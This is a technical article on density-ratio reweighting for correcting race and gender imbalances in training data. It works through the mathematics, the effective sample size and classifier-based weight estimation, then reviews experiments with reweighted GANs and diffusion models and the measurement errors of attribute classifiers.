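# Density-Ratio Reweighting for Race and Gender Bias in Training Data, and the New Biases It Can Introduce

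## How importance weights rebalance a dataset

The examples used to train a machine-learning model often differ from the population the model should learn about. Density-ratio reweighting is a statistical correction for that mismatch that changes how much each example counts during training but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. Kinds of example that are too rare count for more and kinds that are too common count for less, so the model learns roughly as it would from a better-balanced dataset. Researchers use it to address race and gender skews, among other things, where better data can be slow and expensive to gather.

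Dataset bias here means a difference between the distribution that the training data came from and the target distribution, which the model should learn. Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same definition in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, but also require that both distributions cover the same kinds of example and differ only in proportions. A dataset can therefore be biased for one purpose and fine for another. For example, a set of photographs of nurses, mostly women, may be a faithful sample of nurses but a badly biased sample of adults.

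A dataset of 10,000 face photographs might contain 9,000 of women and 1,000 of men when the target is half and half. Training adjusts a model to make its average loss small, where the loss measures how badly the model does on one example. Women supply nine tenths of the terms in a plain average over this dataset, so a model can do poorly on men and still have a low average. If the loss averages 0.2 on women and 0.6 on men, the plain average, which ordinary training minimises, is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24. The same model's average loss on the half-and-half target, which training should minimise instead, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40.

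### The identity behind the weights

Write p(x) for the probability of an example x under the target, q(x) for its probability under the training distribution, and L(x) for the model's loss on it. The average loss under the target is the sum of p(x) · L(x) over all possible examples. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever p(x) is:

Σ p(x) · L(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · L(x)

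The right-hand side is an average under the training distribution. The fraction p(x) / q(x) is the density ratio, which is how likely an example is under the target distribution divided by how likely it is under the training distribution. When this ratio multiplies an example's loss, it is called an importance weight. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the proof in that form.

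For the faces, each photograph of a woman gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556 and each photograph of a man gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted average over the training set is 0.9 × 0.556 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.40, which matches the target figure without adding any new photographs.

### The cost in precision

A thousand men now carry half of the total weight, so a few odd photographs among them can move the average in a way they could not before. The usual gauge of this cost is the effective sample size: the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision as the weighted set. The formula goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965:

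effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If the losses on individual examples are independent, each with variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² · Σ w² / (Σ w)². A plain average over N examples has variance σ² / N. Setting the two variances equal and solving for N gives Kish's formula.

For the faces, the weights add up to 9,000 × 0.556 + 1,000 × 5 = 10,000, and their squares add up to about 2,778 + 25,000 = 27,778. Dividing 10,000² by 27,778 gives 3,600, so the reweighted set is equivalent to about 3,600 photographs drawn from the balanced population. That is still better than discarding 8,000 women to leave 1,000 of each, which keeps only 2,000 photographs. But the effective sample size falls steeply as the skew grows. For a half-and-half target and a minority share of m, it is 4m(1 − m) times the number of photographs. That is 36 per cent of the dataset when 10 per cent of the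 photographs are of men, but just under 4 per cent when 1 per cent are, which makes 10,000 photographs equivalent to 396.

Survey statisticians routinely check the effective sample size. The paper *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for weighting surveys, notes that Kish's formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the quantity of interest. Weighting by gender breaks that assumption whenever the loss differs between women and men, so 3,600 is only a guide. A single figure for the whole dataset can also overstate how much data there is on the smaller group. Everything the model learns about men still comes from the same 1,000 photographs, whatever their weight. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) computes the effective size separately for each of the two groups it compares, which would be sensible here too.

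### Estimating the ratio without labels

The arithmetic so far assumed that somebody had marked every face as a woman's or a man's. Large image collections often carry no such marks. The way round this is to find a reference set, a small dataset taken to represent the target, and to train a classifier to tell reference examples from training examples. Grover, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, set out the derivation. Let c(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from the reference set. By Bayes' rule, the odds c / (1 − c) equal the density ratio multiplied by the relative sizes of the two sets. Undoing that multiplication gives

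p(x) / q(x) = (size of training set / size of reference set) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

Suppose the reference set holds 500 women and 500 men and differs from the 10,000 training photographs only in its gender balance. The two sets together contain 1,500 photographs of men, 500 of them from the reference set, so the best possible classifier gives c = 1/3 for each man. The odds are then 1/2, and multiplying by ten, because the training set is ten times as large as the reference set, gives a weight of 5. For women, 500 of the 9,500 photographs come from the reference set, which gives c = 0.0526, odds of 0.0556 and a weight of 0.556. These are the same weights as before, calculated without gender labels.

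This method depends heavily on the assumption that the two sets differ only in gender, because the classifier learns any difference that separates them. If the reference photographs were taken in a studio with a grey backdrop and the training photographs came from the web, training photographs with grey backdrops will get high weights.

Some other estimators choose weights that make the averages of the weighted training data match those of the target. Kimura and Hino point out that matching any finite number of these averages need not produce the true ratio, even with unlimited data. Researchers working on image generators have repeatedly used the classifier method, partly because image classifiers were already good.

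### Weights from counts

Where labels for group and outcome do exist, a table of counts can replace the classifier. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed this version and called it "reweighing"; the name used here is count-based reweighting. Their problem was a little different from the one with the faces. They had in mind records such as past hiring decisions, in which women may be numerous enough but have too few favourable outcomes. The weight for a person is

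P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is how common the person's combination of group and outcome would be if the two were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Kamiran and Calders use an example of ten job applicants, five women and five men. Employers accepted two of the women and four of the men. The weight for an accepted woman is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5, and the other weights are calculated the same way.

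| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

After weighting, three fifths of each group are accepted, and nobody's recorded outcome has changed.

This formula is also a density ratio. Its target is an imaginary population with the same share of women and the same overall acceptance rate as the real data, but in which gender and acceptance are independent. Within each of the four cells, the distribution of all other characteristics stays the same, so dividing the target probability by the training probability cancels it and leaves the formula above.

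Count-based weights remove the association between group and outcome, but they don't change each group's share of the dataset, so they can't make up for missing people. Women were half of the applicants before weighting and are still half afterwards. Had they been a tenth, they would have stayed a tenth. If two groups have the same rate of favourable outcomes, every weight equals 1, however rare one of the groups is. The method can also give a few records much of a group's total weight. In the example, the one rejected man carries two fifths of all the weight on men.

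### From surveys to shifted data

The idea behind importance weights is older than machine learning. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) deals with surveys that are more likely to select some people than others. Its estimator weights each respondent by one over their probability of selection, so a person with a one-in-nine chance of being selected stands for nine people.

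The faces fit this scheme exactly if we imagine a population of 9,000 women and 9,000 men, from which a collector photographed every woman and one man in nine. The survey weights are then 1 for women and 9 for men. Multiplying both by the overall selection rate, 10,000 out of 18,000, gives 0.556 and 5. In 2004, Bianca Zadrozny combined the two views with a weight equal to the overall probability of selection divided by the probability for an example of that kind. As Kimura and Hino present it, her result holds if selection depends on an example's visible features but not additionally on its outcome. Anyone who scrapes images from the web has to estimate the selection probabilities, which a survey designer would know from having set them.

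Machine learning researchers took up the idea chiefly through the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who described covariate shift in 2000. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between training and use, but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a hospital's patients may be older than those in the training data, but patients of the same age and condition face the same risk in both groups. Shimodaira proposed minimising the loss weighted by the density ratio. He also found that, with enough data, the weights matter only when the model is too simple to express the true relation, because a model that can express it will learn it with or without them.

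In experiments the fully weighted version was unstable, so Shimodaira raised each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights for the faces become 0.745 and 2.236. Men's share of the total weight then rises from 10 per cent to 25 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent that full weighting gives, and the effective sample size is 8,000 rather than 3,600. This makes estimates more precise but corrects only part of the imbalance. Later researchers limited large weights in other ways, such as mixing some of the target distribution into the denominator, which caps the ratio.

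### Two measures of fairness

For models that predict an outcome, researchers usually judge the result of reweighting by comparing groups. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures common in this field. The first, demographic parity, holds when the model makes positive predictions at the same rate in each group, and the difference between the two rates shows how far the model is from parity. Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination with this difference. Among their ten applicants, the recorded decisions differ by 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points. The second measure, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that a model misses. If 100 women have a disease and the model flags 70 of them, the rate for women is 30 per cent.

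A model with equal error rates across groups can still fail demographic parity when the groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in group A have a disease and 100 of 1,000 in group B. A perfect model flags exactly those people, so it makes no errors in either group but fails demographic parity by ten percentage points. If the model had to flag 150 people in each group, it would miss at least 50 sick people in group A, a false negative rate of at least 25 per cent, and flag at least 50 healthy people in group B. Count-based reweighting targets a population in which group and outcome are independent, so it pushes a model towards demographic parity whether or not the user intended that.

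### What has to hold

The identity is exact, so when reweighting goes wrong, either one of the identity's assumptions does not hold or the problem arises between the weighted loss and the finished model.

The most basic requirement is overlap, which means that every kind of example in the target must also occur in the training data. If the face set contained no men, their weight would be 0.5 / 0, and no weight could make up for the missing photographs. The problem is harder to notice when a group is almost absent, because the formula still returns a number. With one man among the 10,000, his photograph gets a weight of 5,000 and supplies half of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 4. There is also less theory to support reweighting in such cases. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), a large part of existing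 work assumes either that the ratio stays below some fixed limit or that the analyst knows it exactly. An analyst who cannot see the gap directly can sometimes detect it from the weights. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) recommends checking the effective sample size, since a sharp drop means that only a few data points resemble the target.

Reweighting by group also requires each group's members in the dataset to resemble its members in the target set. Suppose a dataset is 10 per cent men, and that 80 per cent of the men but only 10 per cent of the women are over 50, as might happen if the men are company directors and the women are fashion models. Weighting men and women equally raises the share of people over 50 from 17 to 45 per cent. If 10 per cent of both men and women in the target set are over 50, the correction has turned a small excess of older faces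 into a large one. Choi and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that images within each group follow the same distribution in both sets. A classifier that uses the whole image can reduce the problem by giving older men less weight than younger ones, as long as the data include some younger men, but it cannot correct for differences that are undetectable in the image.

The ratio also has to be accurate. Grover and colleagues say that an imperfect classifier can reduce bias but will not eliminate it. An overconfident classifier causes further problems. If it picks up on an artefact that distinguishes the two sets, it assigns probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the odds c / (1 − c) become extremely small or large. Their remedies are to rescale the weights within each batch, raise them to a power as Shimodaira did, or set a minimum weight. Choi and colleagues check that the classifier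 is calibrated, a check they call necessary but insufficient. If a classifier is calibrated, about 30 per cent of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.3 come from the reference set.

Density ratios are harder to estimate when the two datasets are very different. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that a classifier can then separate the examples almost perfectly but still estimate the ratio poorly. The problem began at a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between distributions, of about 20 nats. Their own method splits the gap into smaller steps. The gender skew in the face example comes to only about half a nat, but differences in lighting, cropping and source can produce a gap of 20, and an estimator that works on whole images has to handle all of them at once. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate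 Shift* (2025) notes that no efficient method can handle covariate shift in full generality without extra assumptions about the distributions or the function under study.

Someone also has to choose a good target. Aiming for half women and half men is a choice, and so is using a particular reference set, though that choice is often less visible. Choi and colleagues concede in a footnote that there may be no such thing as a dataset devoid of bias. Count-based weights have a target built into their formula, which is that group and outcome should be independent. That is reasonable for hiring decisions distorted by prejudice but bad for breast cancer, which Ionescu and colleagues give as an example of a condition whose true rate differs between women and men.

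Weights change how much a record counts but not its content, so the recorded outcomes need to be right, or wrong in a way that the weights happen to offset. Data have label bias when the recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Kamiran and Calders designed their method for such a case, in which past employers had favoured white men, and they accepted that the historical labels only partly represent the task. Their weights help there because the direction of the error is known. If the labels are accurate and the base rates really differ, the same formula removes a true difference, and an analyst cannot tell from the table of counts which situation applies.

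Finally, reweighting works only if the learner responds to the weights. Some algorithms cannot accept weights, so for those Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample in which each cell appears in proportion to its weight. Weights also have little effect on a model flexible enough to fit every training example almost perfectly, because its loss on each photograph is close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied by five. Shimodaira's result suggested this long before large neural networks were common.

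Rhodes and colleagues had a stake in the method's success because they were offering a better way to estimate the ratio. In their closing statement on wider impact, they welcomed the method's use to correct racial and gender skews in datasets. They also warned that density-ratio methods are not a cure-all and that the technique may "introduce new biases when correcting for existing ones". They gave no example, but asked later researchers to watch for new biases.

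## Balancing gender in generated faces: the 2020 CelebA experiment

Choi and colleagues brought classifier-based weights to image generators in 2020, and OpenAI later used the same approach on DALL-E 2. Choi and colleagues trained a BigGAN, a generative adversarial network in which a generator produces images, a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs, and the two improve by competing. The photographs came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each, including gender and black hair. The labels were used to build skewed datasets and to check the results. The reweighting didn't use them, because it was meant to correct a skew that nobody had labelled.

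### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a large biased set of photographs and a reference set, and first trains a classifier to tell them apart. Each photograph in the biased set gets a weight equal to the classifier's odds that it came from the reference set, and each reference photograph gets a weight of 1. The algorithm then trains a new BigGAN on both sets mixed together. At every step, it draws a random batch, multiplies the loss on each photograph by its weight, averages the results and adjusts the model to improve that average.

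These odds lack the correction for set size in the general formula. Choi and colleagues could leave it out because they trained the classifier on batches with equal numbers of photographs from each set. Without this balancing, the classifier assigned every photograph to the larger set. If the biased set is 90 per cent female and the reference set is half female, the best possible classifier gives a photograph of a woman a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357 of coming from the reference set, and a photograph of a man 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833. The odds are 0.556 for women and 5 for men, the same weights as in the earlier face example.

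### Three skewed datasets

The first two experiments used biased sets that were 90 and 80 per cent female, each with a reference set split evenly by gender. The third grouped faces by gender and by whether they had black hair, and its reference set was split evenly among the four groups. The table gives the make-up of the third experiment's biased set, the weights that would correct it exactly, and the number of faces in each group among 100 produced by the reweighted generator.

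| Group | Biased set | Reference set | Exact weight | Generated, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women without black hair | 43.7% | 25% | 0.57 | 37 |
| Women with black hair | 6.3% | 25% | 3.97 | 22 |
| Men without black hair | 41.5% | 25% | 0.60 | 20 |
| Men with black hair | 8.5% | 25% | 2.94 | 21 |

The reference set was 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent as large as the biased set. The largest size is generous, since anyone with that much balanced data needs a correction less. It also makes the comparison easier for a generator without weights, because adding an equally large balanced set to one that is 90 per cent female lowers the female share to 70 per cent.

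Choi and colleagues compared reweighting with three alternatives. The first was a generator trained on both sets with equal weights. The second was also trained on both, but with each photograph labelled by set so that they could later request images like those in the reference set. The third was trained only on the reference set and produced no recognisable images.

### Results

Choi and colleagues used an attribute classifier, a model that guesses gender or another attribute from an image, to count how many generated images belonged to each group. It classified gender correctly on 98 per cent of real test photographs. They then calculated the "fairness discrepancy", the square root of the summed squared differences between each group's share of the reference set and its share of the generated images. With an evenly split reference set, a 90/10 split in the generated images scores 0.566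 and a 52/48 split scores 0.028.

With the 90 per cent female set, a sample of 100 images from the reweighted generator contained 52 women and 48 men, while a sample from the equal-weight generator was 67 per cent female. Averaged over the four reference sizes, reweighting cut the discrepancy by 49.3 per cent compared with equal weights and by 25.0 per cent compared with tagging. The cuts were 23.9 and 12.2 per cent for the 80 per cent female set, and 32.5 and 4.4 per cent for the four-group set.

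The paper's headline figure, an average reduction of up to 34.6 per cent, comes from averaging twice. The mean of 49.3 and 23.9 is 36.6, and the mean of 36.6 and 32.5 is 34.6. A plain average of the three results would be 35.2, which is little different, but neither average shows that the reductions ranged from 23.9 to 49.3 per cent.

The result with four groups is less even than the others. Black-haired people rose from 15 per cent of the biased set to 43 of the 100 generated faces, which is close to half. The biased set was evenly split by gender, but the generated sample had 59 women and 41 men, so correcting hair colour may have introduced a gender skew. The evidence is weak, because a balanced generator would produce a split at least this uneven in about 9 per cent of samples of 100, and the attribute classifier for this experiment was only about 88 per cent accurate.

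Reweighting worked almost perfectly on a simpler problem. Choi and colleagues took computer-drawn scenes with red or blue floors, made one colour nine times as common as the other, and used reweighting to cut the discrepancy from 0.468 to 0.002. To test whether the generated faces could make another model fairer, they added them to the training data of a classifier that predicts whether CelebA's annotators had labelled a face attractive. This reduced the classifier's departure from demographic parity from 0.038 to 0.002, but its accuracy fell from 79 to 75 per cent.

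### Checking the weights with Theorem 1

Someone without labels cannot compare the estimated weights with the true ones photograph by photograph. Theorem 1 in the paper offers an indirect check, by giving the lowest average loss that any classifier could reach if the two sets differ only in the proportions of their groups. The loss here is the cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct set. Write p for a group's share of the reference set and q for its share of the biased set. With equal numbers from the two sets, the lowest loss is

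−½ Σ p · ln[p / (p + q)] − ½ Σ q · ln[q / (p + q)]

where the sums run over the groups. The proof needs two assumptions. Each image must belong to exactly one group, and images within a group must follow the same distribution in both sets. Everything except the group shares then cancels out of the density ratio, which becomes p / q for every image in the group. The best classifier's answer therefore depends only on the group, and putting that answer into the cross-entropy gives the formula.

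For the 90 per cent female set, the formula gives a best possible loss of 0.591, and the trained classifier reached 0.605. Choi and colleagues describe the losses in all three experiments as very close to the best possible. But a classifier that always answered one half would score 0.693, so the range between uninformed guessing and the best possible loss is narrow. The last column below gives the share of that range the trained classifier covered.

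| Biased set | Lowest possible loss | Trained classifier | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% female | 0.591 | 0.605 | 86% |
| 80% female | 0.642 | 0.650 | 84% |
| Gender and black hair | 0.619 | 0.654 | 53% |

By this measure, the classifier learned only about half of what it could have in the four-group experiment, which may help explain the uneven output. These figures also come from the largest reference set, which gave the classifier the most data to learn from.

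The experiment satisfied the theorem's main assumption because Choi and colleagues divided one collection between the two sets, so the women in both came from the same pool of photographs, and so did the men. Real reference sets usually come from a different source than the biased set, and a classifier can then use other differences, such as the grey studio backdrop in the earlier example, to get its loss below 0.591. A loss on new photographs clearly below this theoretical minimum therefore suggests that the sets differ in more than their group proportions. This check requires knowing roughly what share of the biased set each group makes up, but not the group of each photograph.

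### Small reference sets

The method's main practical attraction is that the reference set can be small. Um and Suh (2023) tested how small it could be in *A Fair Generative Model Using Le Cam Divergence*. They built the datasets the same way, with a biased set of 67,507 photographs that was 90 per cent female, and shrank the reference set to 1 per cent of that set's size, or about 675 photographs.

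Instead of weights, Um and Suh's method uses a second discriminator, which compares the generated images with the reference set, while the first still compares them with the biased set. The generator minimises a mixture of the two distances, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls how much the reference set counts. The distance from the reference set is the Le Cam divergence, Σ (p − g)² / (p + g), where p is the probability of an image under the reference distribution and g its probability under the generator. This sum is at most 2, whereas a density ratio has no upper limit. They chose this divergence because earlier work had found it reliable with little data.

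They also measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features that a standard image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images. Unrealistic images and a lack of variety both raise the FID, so lower is better. The first three columns of figures below show the percentage of images with the more common gender, calculated from Um and Suh's discrepancies, and 50 is ideal. The last two show the FID for images of men only.

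| Method | Balance, 10% reference | Balance, 2.5% | Balance, 1% | Men's FID, 10% | Men's FID, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 89 | 90 | 91 | 12.7 | 15.9 |
| Reference set only | 58 | 61 | 82 | 32.3 | 92.3 |
| Reweighting | 57 | 67 | 74 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Le Cam | 53 | 59 | 60 | 14.5 | 23.1 |

Reweighting removed most of the skew with a 10 per cent reference set, but with a 1 per cent set about three quarters of the images still showed one gender. Um and Suh attribute the decline to inaccurate weights, which is plausible because the classifier had so few reference photographs to learn from and may have been overconfident about them. With the smallest reference set, the Le Cam method had a discrepancy of 0.146, compared with 0.344 for reweighting. Um and Suh ran the comparison to promote their own method, so its lead may be overstated.

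They also tested race, on two smaller datasets that were 90 per cent white. The UTKFace dataset contrasted white with non-white faces and had about 10,000 photographs in its biased set. The FairFace dataset contrasted white with Black faces and had about 20,000. With a 10 per cent reference set, reweighting lowered the white share of the generated images from 82 to 70 per cent on UTKFace and from 81 to 72 per cent on FairFace. The Le Cam method lowered both to about 57 per cent or slightly less.

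On UTKFace with a 25 per cent reference set, the generator trained only on the reference photographs did better than reweighting. Its discrepancy was 0.007 against 0.178, and its FID for non-white faces was about the same, at 35.7 against 35.0. Adding the 10,000 biased photographs barely improved the FID and introduced much of their skew into the generated faces. This result also conflicts with the finding of Choi and colleagues, if taken as a general rule, that training on the reference set alone gives nothing recognisable.

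### Quality and variety within groups

Choi and colleagues warn that their method makes the output more varied in gender but less varied in other features, because the additional images of the rarer group come from fewer examples. They report only a slight loss of image quality overall.

Um and Suh's figures suggest a larger loss for the group the weights were meant to help. With a 10 per cent reference set, the FID for men was 12.7 under equal weights and 25.7 under reweighting. Both generators learned from the same photographs of men, so scarcity alone cannot explain the difference. Training with the weights made men appear more often, but it must also have made their images worse, less varied or both. The same happened with race. Reweighting raised the FID for non-white faces on UTKFace from 19.9 to 36.4, and for Black faces on FairFace from 25.8 to 33.3.

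In *Equalized Generative Treatment*, Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026) prove that a generator can match the target group shares exactly and still represent one group much worse than another. A measure based only on group shares cannot detect this difference. In their simplest example, two groups each make up half of the data, and the model has an overall error of 1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. That error can be the average of 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other.

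They then tested reweighting on diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, using a face dataset that was 44 per cent male. They measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall, roughly the share of real variety that the generator covers. In one version of the model, reweighting narrowed the gender gap in recall from 4.2 to 2.3 percentage points but barely changed the precision gap, from 2.0 to 1.8. In another version, it narrowed the recall gap from 4.4 to 3.0 points and the precision gap from 2.1 to 0.8. So reweighting does not always widen the quality gap between genders, although this was a mild test because the data were nearly balanced.

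Training on whichever group currently had the higher loss worked more consistently, and in the first version it reduced the gaps to 0.1 and 0.2 points. However, it also lowered recall for the better-served group from 91.7 to 86.6 per cent.

### Errors in counting who appears

Nearly all of these results depend on an attribute classifier, and its mistakes don't cancel out when it is better at recognising one group than another. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 per cent of women and 85 per cent of men. In a set of 50 women and 50 men, it labels 47.5 of the women and 7.5 of the men as women, so an even set is measured as 55 per cent women. If it labels exactly half of a generator's faces as women, only about 44 per cent of them are. Teo and Cheung (2021), in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had already pointed out that, for this reason, a perfectly fair generator might not score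 zero.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) later measured how classifier errors distort the estimated gender balance of real generators. Paid workers labelled about 9,000 images from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. They labelled 64.2 per cent of the faces from one generator, StyleGAN2, as women. A classifier that correctly labelled 94.7 per cent of women and 98.3 per cent of men gave an estimate of 61.0 per cent. A weaker classifier, which correctly labelled 80.1 per cent of women and 91.9 per cent of men, gave 53.2 per cent, which would make a clearly skewed generator look almost fair.

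If the two accuracies are known, simple algebra recovers the true share:

true share of women = (observed share − error rate on men) / (accuracy on women − error rate on men)

For the better classifier, this gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638, much closer to the workers' 0.642. The formula is older than image generators. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, uses it to correct for an automated judge's mistakes and calls it the "adjusted count method".

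Teo and colleagues argue that errors of this size cast doubt on earlier reports of progress, including the 2020 experiment. They calculate that reweighting improved fairness by only 2.35 per cent, less than the smallest error they found, 4.98 per cent. But the 2.35 per cent is the relative change in one group's share, while the 49.3 per cent reported by Choi and colleagues is a reduction in the discrepancy, so the two are not comparable. Um and Suh also found that reweighting moved the share of the more common gender from 89 to 57 per cent, a change too large for an error of a few points to explain.

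The criticism matters more for small differences. If the classifier in the 2020 experiment had the error rates of the better one above, the true number behind its count of 52 women in 100 would be about 54. Rankings of rival methods can depend on even smaller gaps. In *Fair Generative Models via Transfer Learning*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) proposed adapting an already trained generator, a method that can work without access to the original biased data. In one test with a 90 per cent skew, their method scored 0.105 against 0.107 for reweighting. That gap is less than a fifth of a percentage point in the gender split, and their later work on measurement shows that a gap this small means little.

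The correction is only as reliable as the classifier accuracies it uses, which researchers usually measure on real photographs. Teo and colleagues found similar accuracies on generated faces. Mistakes in the labels are harder to catch, because a classifier can learn them and then appear accurate when tested against the same faulty labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) estimates that 20.9 per cent of the negative labels for one mouth attribute in CelebA are wrong, compared with 1.6 per cent of the positive ones.

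Classifiers also tend to be less accurate about race than about gender. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that, on generated images, two common tools were more than 99 per cent accurate for gender but 95 to 96 per cent accurate for race. A third was 93 per cent accurate for gender and 88 per cent for race.

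## Diffusion models: when estimated weights discard most of the data

In the 2020 CelebA experiment, the classifier's weights were accurate enough to correct most of a gender skew. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na et al., 2024) applied the same method to diffusion models, but the classifier gave most of the biased photographs almost no weight. In several tests, the reweighted generator did worse than one trained without correcting for the bias.

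### The density chasm

Rhodes and colleagues use the term "density chasm" for the problem that arises when a classifier separates two very different datasets almost perfectly but still estimates their density ratio poorly. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, explain it with two bell curves of width 1, centred on m and −m. The true ratio at a point x is e^(2mx). Logistic regression, which multiplies x by a coefficient and converts the result into a probability, has exactly the right form for this problem, and the fitted coefficient should be 2m.

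Suppose that m is 4 and the classifier is trained on 100 numbers from each curve. There is at least a 93 per cent chance that every number from the first curve is positive and every number from the second is negative. Any positive coefficient then sorts them correctly, and increasing the coefficient always improves the fit to the training data because it moves the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Training therefore pushes the coefficient past its correct value of 8 and towards infinity. Only examples from the region where the curves overlap would stop this, and they are rare. About one number in 32,000 falls on the wrong side of zero when m is 4, and about one in 3.5 million when m is 5.

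Rhodes and colleagues showed that a limited sample alone can cause the problem. They drew 10,000 examples from each of two normal distributions, one a million times narrower than the other. Their model had the correct form and a single parameter, which they could set by exhaustive search, but the estimate was still far from the truth. More data reduced the error very slowly, because each fixed reduction required multiplying the sample size.

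Their solution, telescoping estimation, replaces one hard ratio with a product of easier ones:

p₀ / p₃ = (p₀ / p₁) · (p₁ / p₂) · (p₂ / p₃)

p₀ and p₃ are the two original distributions. The ones in between come from blending random pairs of examples, with a little more of the second example at each step. Neighbouring datasets are hard to tell apart, so a classifier is less likely to become overconfident. In the bell-curve example, seven intermediate curves would divide the distance from 4 to −4 into eight steps of one unit. The ratio for each step is e^x times a constant. The constants cancel, so the product is e^(8x), the correct ratio. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 32 nats across the whole gap but half a nat for each step. In the test with the narrow and broad curves, telescoping was more accurate with 100 examples than a single classifier with 100,000.

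Choi, Liao and Ermon instead pass both datasets through an invertible neural network that maps them into one compact cloud, then train the classifier on the result. The network scales both densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio and Kullback–Leibler divergence stay the same. Any improvement must therefore come from making the ratio easier for the classifier to learn.

Researchers have since replaced the separate steps with a continuous path between the distributions. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) criticises telescoping for needing a separate network for each step, although Rhodes and colleagues shared most layers between steps. It also argues that a small number of steps doesn't fully close the chasm. Continuous paths require slow numerical integration, which *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) tries to avoid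 with an approximation. A path may also fail when the distributions hardly overlap. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) calls this case the support chasm and addresses it by adding random noise along the path.

### Reweighting a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to photographs, in amounts ranging from barely any to enough to hide the picture completely. A network learns to estimate the score, the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and follows these directions in many small steps. The training loss is an average over photographs, so we can multiply each photograph's loss by an importance weight, as before.

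Kim and colleagues used FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, to build biased sets of 40,000 images, 80 or 90 per cent of them of women. Their reference sets were random samples of 500 or 5,000 images (1.25 or 12.5 per cent of the size of a biased set) from a balanced set of 50,000. The table shows each generator's FID, measured against the whole balanced set, so poor images and a gender skew both raise it. The last row is their own method, explained below.

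| Training method | 80% female, 1.25% reference | 80% female, 12.5% | 90% female, 1.25% | 90% female, 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 12.69 | 6.22 | 12.69 | 6.22 |
| Equal weights | 7.29 | 4.88 | 8.59 | 5.75 |
| Ordinary reweighting | 11.30 | 5.50 | 11.68 | 5.60 |
| Noise-dependent method | 7.10 | 4.49 | 8.06 | 4.83 |

Ordinary reweighting did worse than equal weights in three of the four tests. The exception was the test with the stronger skew and the larger reference set, where it scored 5.60 against 5.75 for equal weights. With the small reference set it did much worse than equal weights, and its results were much closer to those of a generator trained without the biased photographs.

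This happened because the classifier estimated the weights inaccurately. In the test with 80 per cent women and 5,000 reference photographs, it gave more than three quarters of the biased set weights below 0.01. If it had learned only the difference in gender balance, no photograph would have had a weight below 0.6. The correct weights would have left an effective sample size of 25,600 out of 40,000. The estimated weights left about 10,000 at most, and fewer if the remaining weights were uneven.

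Kim and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the density chasm, which they say arises when distributions are far apart or samples are small. Distance is an unlikely cause here, because both sets came from the same collection and changing the share of women from 80 to 50 per cent creates a gap of only 0.22 nats, far below the 20 nats at which Rhodes and colleagues found problems. More likely, the classifier learned to recognise individual pictures because it had few reference photographs, each made up of 12,288 numbers. It had also picked up the gender difference, since men tended to get higher weights than women.

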